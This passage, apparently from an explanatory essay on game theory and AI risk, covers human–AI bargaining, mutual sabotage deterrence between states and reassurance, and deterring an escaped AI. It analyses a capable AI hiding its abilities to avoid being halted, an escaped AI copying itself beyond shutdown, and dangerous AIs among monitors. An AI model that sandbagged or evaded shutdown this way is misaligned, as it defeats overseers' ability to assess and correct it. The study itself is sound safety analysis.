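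Mohseni uses the model to answer Salib and Goldstein. Comparative advantage means that humans add something to what AI can produce, but that may be less than they need. If they add 2% and need 30%, an AI that doesn't care about them has no reason to give them what they need. Rights to trade and own property last only while the AI gains more by respecting them than by breaking them.

People who can undercut each other also have little bargaining power. If several countries could supply the chips an AI needs, each would have to accept a low price. A small group that controlled the only supply could do very well, but everyone else would depend on how that group treated them.

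Mohseni assumes that as AI becomes more capable, it will depend less on humans and humans will become less able to damage it. New kinds of work for people could keep AI dependent on them. An AI that could get what it wanted elsewhere might also leave humans alone, in which case they would lose nothing if talks failed. And with growth, supporting humans may take only a very small share of resources. Mohseni replies that this helps only if the AI has some reason to support them, such as caring about them. If its goals are insatiable, it has to care about them more and more as it becomes more capable to keep supporting them, because the resources it leaves to them become more valuable to it.

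Mohseni also applies the commitment problem to humans and AI. Humans who can still halt AI development will do so if they expect later terms to be worse than today's, even if both sides could have gained from continuing. A binding promise by the AI would solve this, but humans would have to be able to enforce it against an AI that might outthink them. Mohseni therefore recommends arranging such promises early, while the AI still needs people.

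### Why a capable AI might appear weak

Humans can halt an AI at the right time only if they know how capable it is. Mohseni shows that if humans would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, such an AI gains by appearing less capable, as long as it loses less by hiding its abilities than it can expect to gain by continuing. The president in the veto model who would have signed the bill at 90 had a similar reason to pretend that he would not.

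This holds whether or not the AI means any harm. An AI that cared about people might still value continuing its work, so discovering that it had hidden an ability would not prove that it was dangerous. And if every highly capable AI hides its abilities, humans can't tell from a poor test result whether an AI is highly capable. Concealment works only if highly capable AIs are fairly rare, because if they were common, humans would have reason to halt even AIs that appeared weak.

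There is some evidence that this is technically possible. Mohseni cites research showing that people can make language models deliberately underperform on tests of their abilities. A poor score therefore need not mean a lack of ability, although making a model underperform is different from a model doing so on its own because it expects humans to halt it.

A rule that halts every AI above some level of capability makes it harder to find out which AIs are above it. Mohseni suggests that the decision to halt an AI should also depend on how safe it is. A capable AI that could show it was safe would then have less to lose by revealing what it could do.

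### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that no great power would let a rival build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental work. The rival could use it to dominate everyone else, or could lose control of it and endanger everyone. They expect governments to disable a rival's project before it succeeds, and call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

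The threats could escalate from spying and covert sabotage to open cyberattacks and finally to missiles. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, say that AI projects are easy targets for now because they need huge data centers, their security is often poor, and few suppliers make the best chips. In particular, they say that using AI to design the next generation of AI with no people involved should prompt sabotage.

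Nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation after an attack, whereas here a government would act before its rival finished its AI project. The threat is more believable because the government might well prefer to carry it out, but the punishment is also weaker. Hendrycks and Khoja report that Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organization RAND objected that a country loses its project whether it halts voluntarily or is sabotaged, so it may as well try to finish it.

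Suppose superintelligence would be worth 100 to a country, an attempt to build it costs 5, and rivals' sabotage would stop the attempt 90% of the time. Trying is then worth 0.1 × 100 − 5 = 5 on average, so the country tries. Sabotage would have to work more than 95% of the time to deter it. But if successful sabotage also did 10 in other damage, such as destroying data centers that ordinary businesses used, trying would be worth 5 − 0.9 × 10 = −4. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that even a threat that fails to stop a project can slow it, because the country has to spend money on protection.

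Others doubt that governments would know when to act. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that a rival's progress is harder to observe than the proposal assumes. David Abecassis thinks self-improving AI could reach superintelligence within days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put this at months or years. They also argue that poor information would be dangerous in any race for superintelligence, and that their proposal would reduce the danger by encouraging inspections and clearer limits.

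The danger would exist without the proposal, but a policy of sabotage gives governments more occasions to act on bad information. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) concludes that such a standoff would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work and was able to sabotage it.

Both conditions may get harder to meet. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, the threat would depend entirely on missiles, a dangerously unstable situation. A commitment problem could also arise before then, because a government that expected its rival to move its data centers out of reach next year would have a reason to attack them this year. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore advise countries not to protect their projects in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation, although the same protection would help keep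 criminals out.

Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* describes the proposal's parallels with nuclear deterrence. He and Oscar Delaney questioned whether one country could get far enough ahead to dominate the others, since the United States and China seemed to be only months apart. If no country could, governments would have less reason to attack. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, examines what would have to change for the proposal to meet the conditions for deterrence.

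People close to the US government are taking the idea of pre-emption seriously. Aliran's *Washington's AI insecurity is edging the world towards catastrophe* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Jacob Stokes, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, called on the government to consider diplomatic, espionage, cyber and military measures. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, reported this as a call to consider strikes on Chinese data centers. Stokes no longer works for the government, so his call does not show that the government has adopted the idea. But foreign officials may still react to such talk, and Aliran, a Malaysian reform group, has already responded with alarm.

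### Convincing rivals that they are safe

Governments might attack less readily if they believed that a stronger rival would leave them alone. Hendrycks and Khoja think governments could never trust a rival that had superintelligence. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States could earn some trust. They suppose that it might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that it could impose its preferred outcomes on all rivals and keep doing so. They think such a lead may not even be possible, but other governments could fear it anyway. Chinese military researchers, for example, treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, a private company, as an extension of American state power.

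Making other governments a little less afraid may be enough to prevent a preventive war. Suppose a government thinks there is a 30% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50% chance that the United States would get one if so, and a 40% chance that the United States would then destroy the government's independence. Together these give a 6% chance of losing its independence. If the government counts that as a loss of 1,000 and a preventive war as a loss of 50, it would attack, because its expected loss from waiting is 60. If American reassurances reduced the 40% estimate to 20%, the expected loss from waiting would fall to 30 and the government would wait.

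Patell and Guest give two reasons why such reassurance is difficult. The first, which they call the power-shift problem, is that a promise has to hold after the United States has become far stronger. Penalties that matter today may look trivial to a country that no longer needs anyone's cooperation. The second, the type-shift problem, is that the United States' intentions may change. Another president may take office, or the same one may become more aggressive once domination is within reach.

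A government can make a promise more believable by accepting a cost. Patell and Guest describe four kinds.

| Kind of cost | When the government pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks the promise | Loss of reputation after a public pledge |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Spending on moving troops |
| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | Upkeep of a base abroad |
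| Reducible cost | Now, but it can recover some of the cost by keeping the promise | Assets that a third party holds |

Sunk costs are a poor way for a government to signal that it is peaceful. Suppose avoiding a preventive war is worth 50 to a peaceful government and 250 to an aggressive one, which could go on to dominate its rivals. Both would pay 40 to look peaceful, so rivals couldn't use the payment to tell them apart. If the signal cost 60, only the aggressive government would pay. Installment costs have the same weakness.

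Tying hands works only if a government would lose more by breaking its promise than it would gain from domination. Voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign enemy, and other countries may no longer be able to. Reducible costs don't depend on anyone's disapproval. For example, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, so that the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked anyone. But an aggressive government might capture the chips, or decide they were worth much less than what it could gain by attacking.

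The strongest reassurance would be to remove the option of dominating other countries, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. The United States could build AI that lacked the abilities needed for domination or reliably refused to help with it, or weapons that could fire only in response to an attack. But developers don't yet know how to make AI refuse reliably, and useful research by an AI might lead to new weapons without such limits. An AI with these limits might also help build a successor without them. Even if the guarantee worked, other governments would need to be sure that no secret AI existed without it, which could require them to track much of the computing power in the United States.

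Reassurance can also cause alarm. If the Pentagon announced strict rules for weapons designed by AI, other governments might conclude that it was about to have such weapons. Patell and Guest think that several measures together might still be enough to reassure rivals who were unsure what the United States could do. These measures include regular diplomacy, more congressional control over the use of force, and AI trained to respect other countries' sovereignty. They are much less hopeful if rivals are certain that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and would want to use it.

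### Deterring an AI outside human control

People can deter an AI that has escaped its operators only if it expects that they can find it and set back its goals. Officials often mention cutting off electricity as a last resort. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, found that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could currently do this both quickly and legally. Officials might not know where the AI was running, and in two recent events, backup power kept data centers going after they lost their grid connection. If the companies involved would not act voluntarily, officials would probably have to go to court.

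An AI that knew this would have little to fear from the threat. A law that let officials act faster would make the threat more believable, but only against an AI on hardware they could identify. An AI with copies elsewhere that could carry on its work would also lose little if officials switched one copy off.

Even a powerful threat would need to come with an assurance. An escaped AI would have no reason to surrender if it expected people to delete it as soon as it did. People could promise to preserve it, or to let it pursue some of its goals, but they would have a strong incentive to break the promise once they regained control of it. This is the commitment problem again, except that humans are now the side that will be stronger later.

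Salib and Goldstein mention another possible threat, an automatic system that would destroy resources an AI valued if the AI took over. The system would not depend on anyone surviving to give the order. But false alarms would weaken the threat, as they do any automatic threat, and could also harm people.

Penalties can also limit dangerous AIs that don't anticipate being penalized, by removing those AIs from the population. Mohseni considers a population of AIs in which those that keep more resources spread faster. Suppose the safe AIs leave 30% of their resources to humans, the dangerous ones leave nothing, and monitors take away half the resources of any dangerous AI they catch. The monitors then have to catch at least 60% of the dangerous AIs to stop them from spreading.

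Monitoring becomes harder if the monitors are AIs from the same population. Suppose they would catch 90% of the dangerous AIs if all the monitors were safe, and that this rate falls in proportion to the share of monitors that are dangerous. Once more than a third of the population is dangerous, the monitors catch too few to stop the rest from becoming dangerous too. Mohseni therefore recommends choosing monitors from outside the population they watch.

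Deterrence is most likely to work on an AI of moderate power that runs on known hardware, still needs people, and can expect to be better off if it stops. An AI that had already copied itself widely and no longer needed human help would be much harder to deter, so people would have to rely on having made it safe beforehand.
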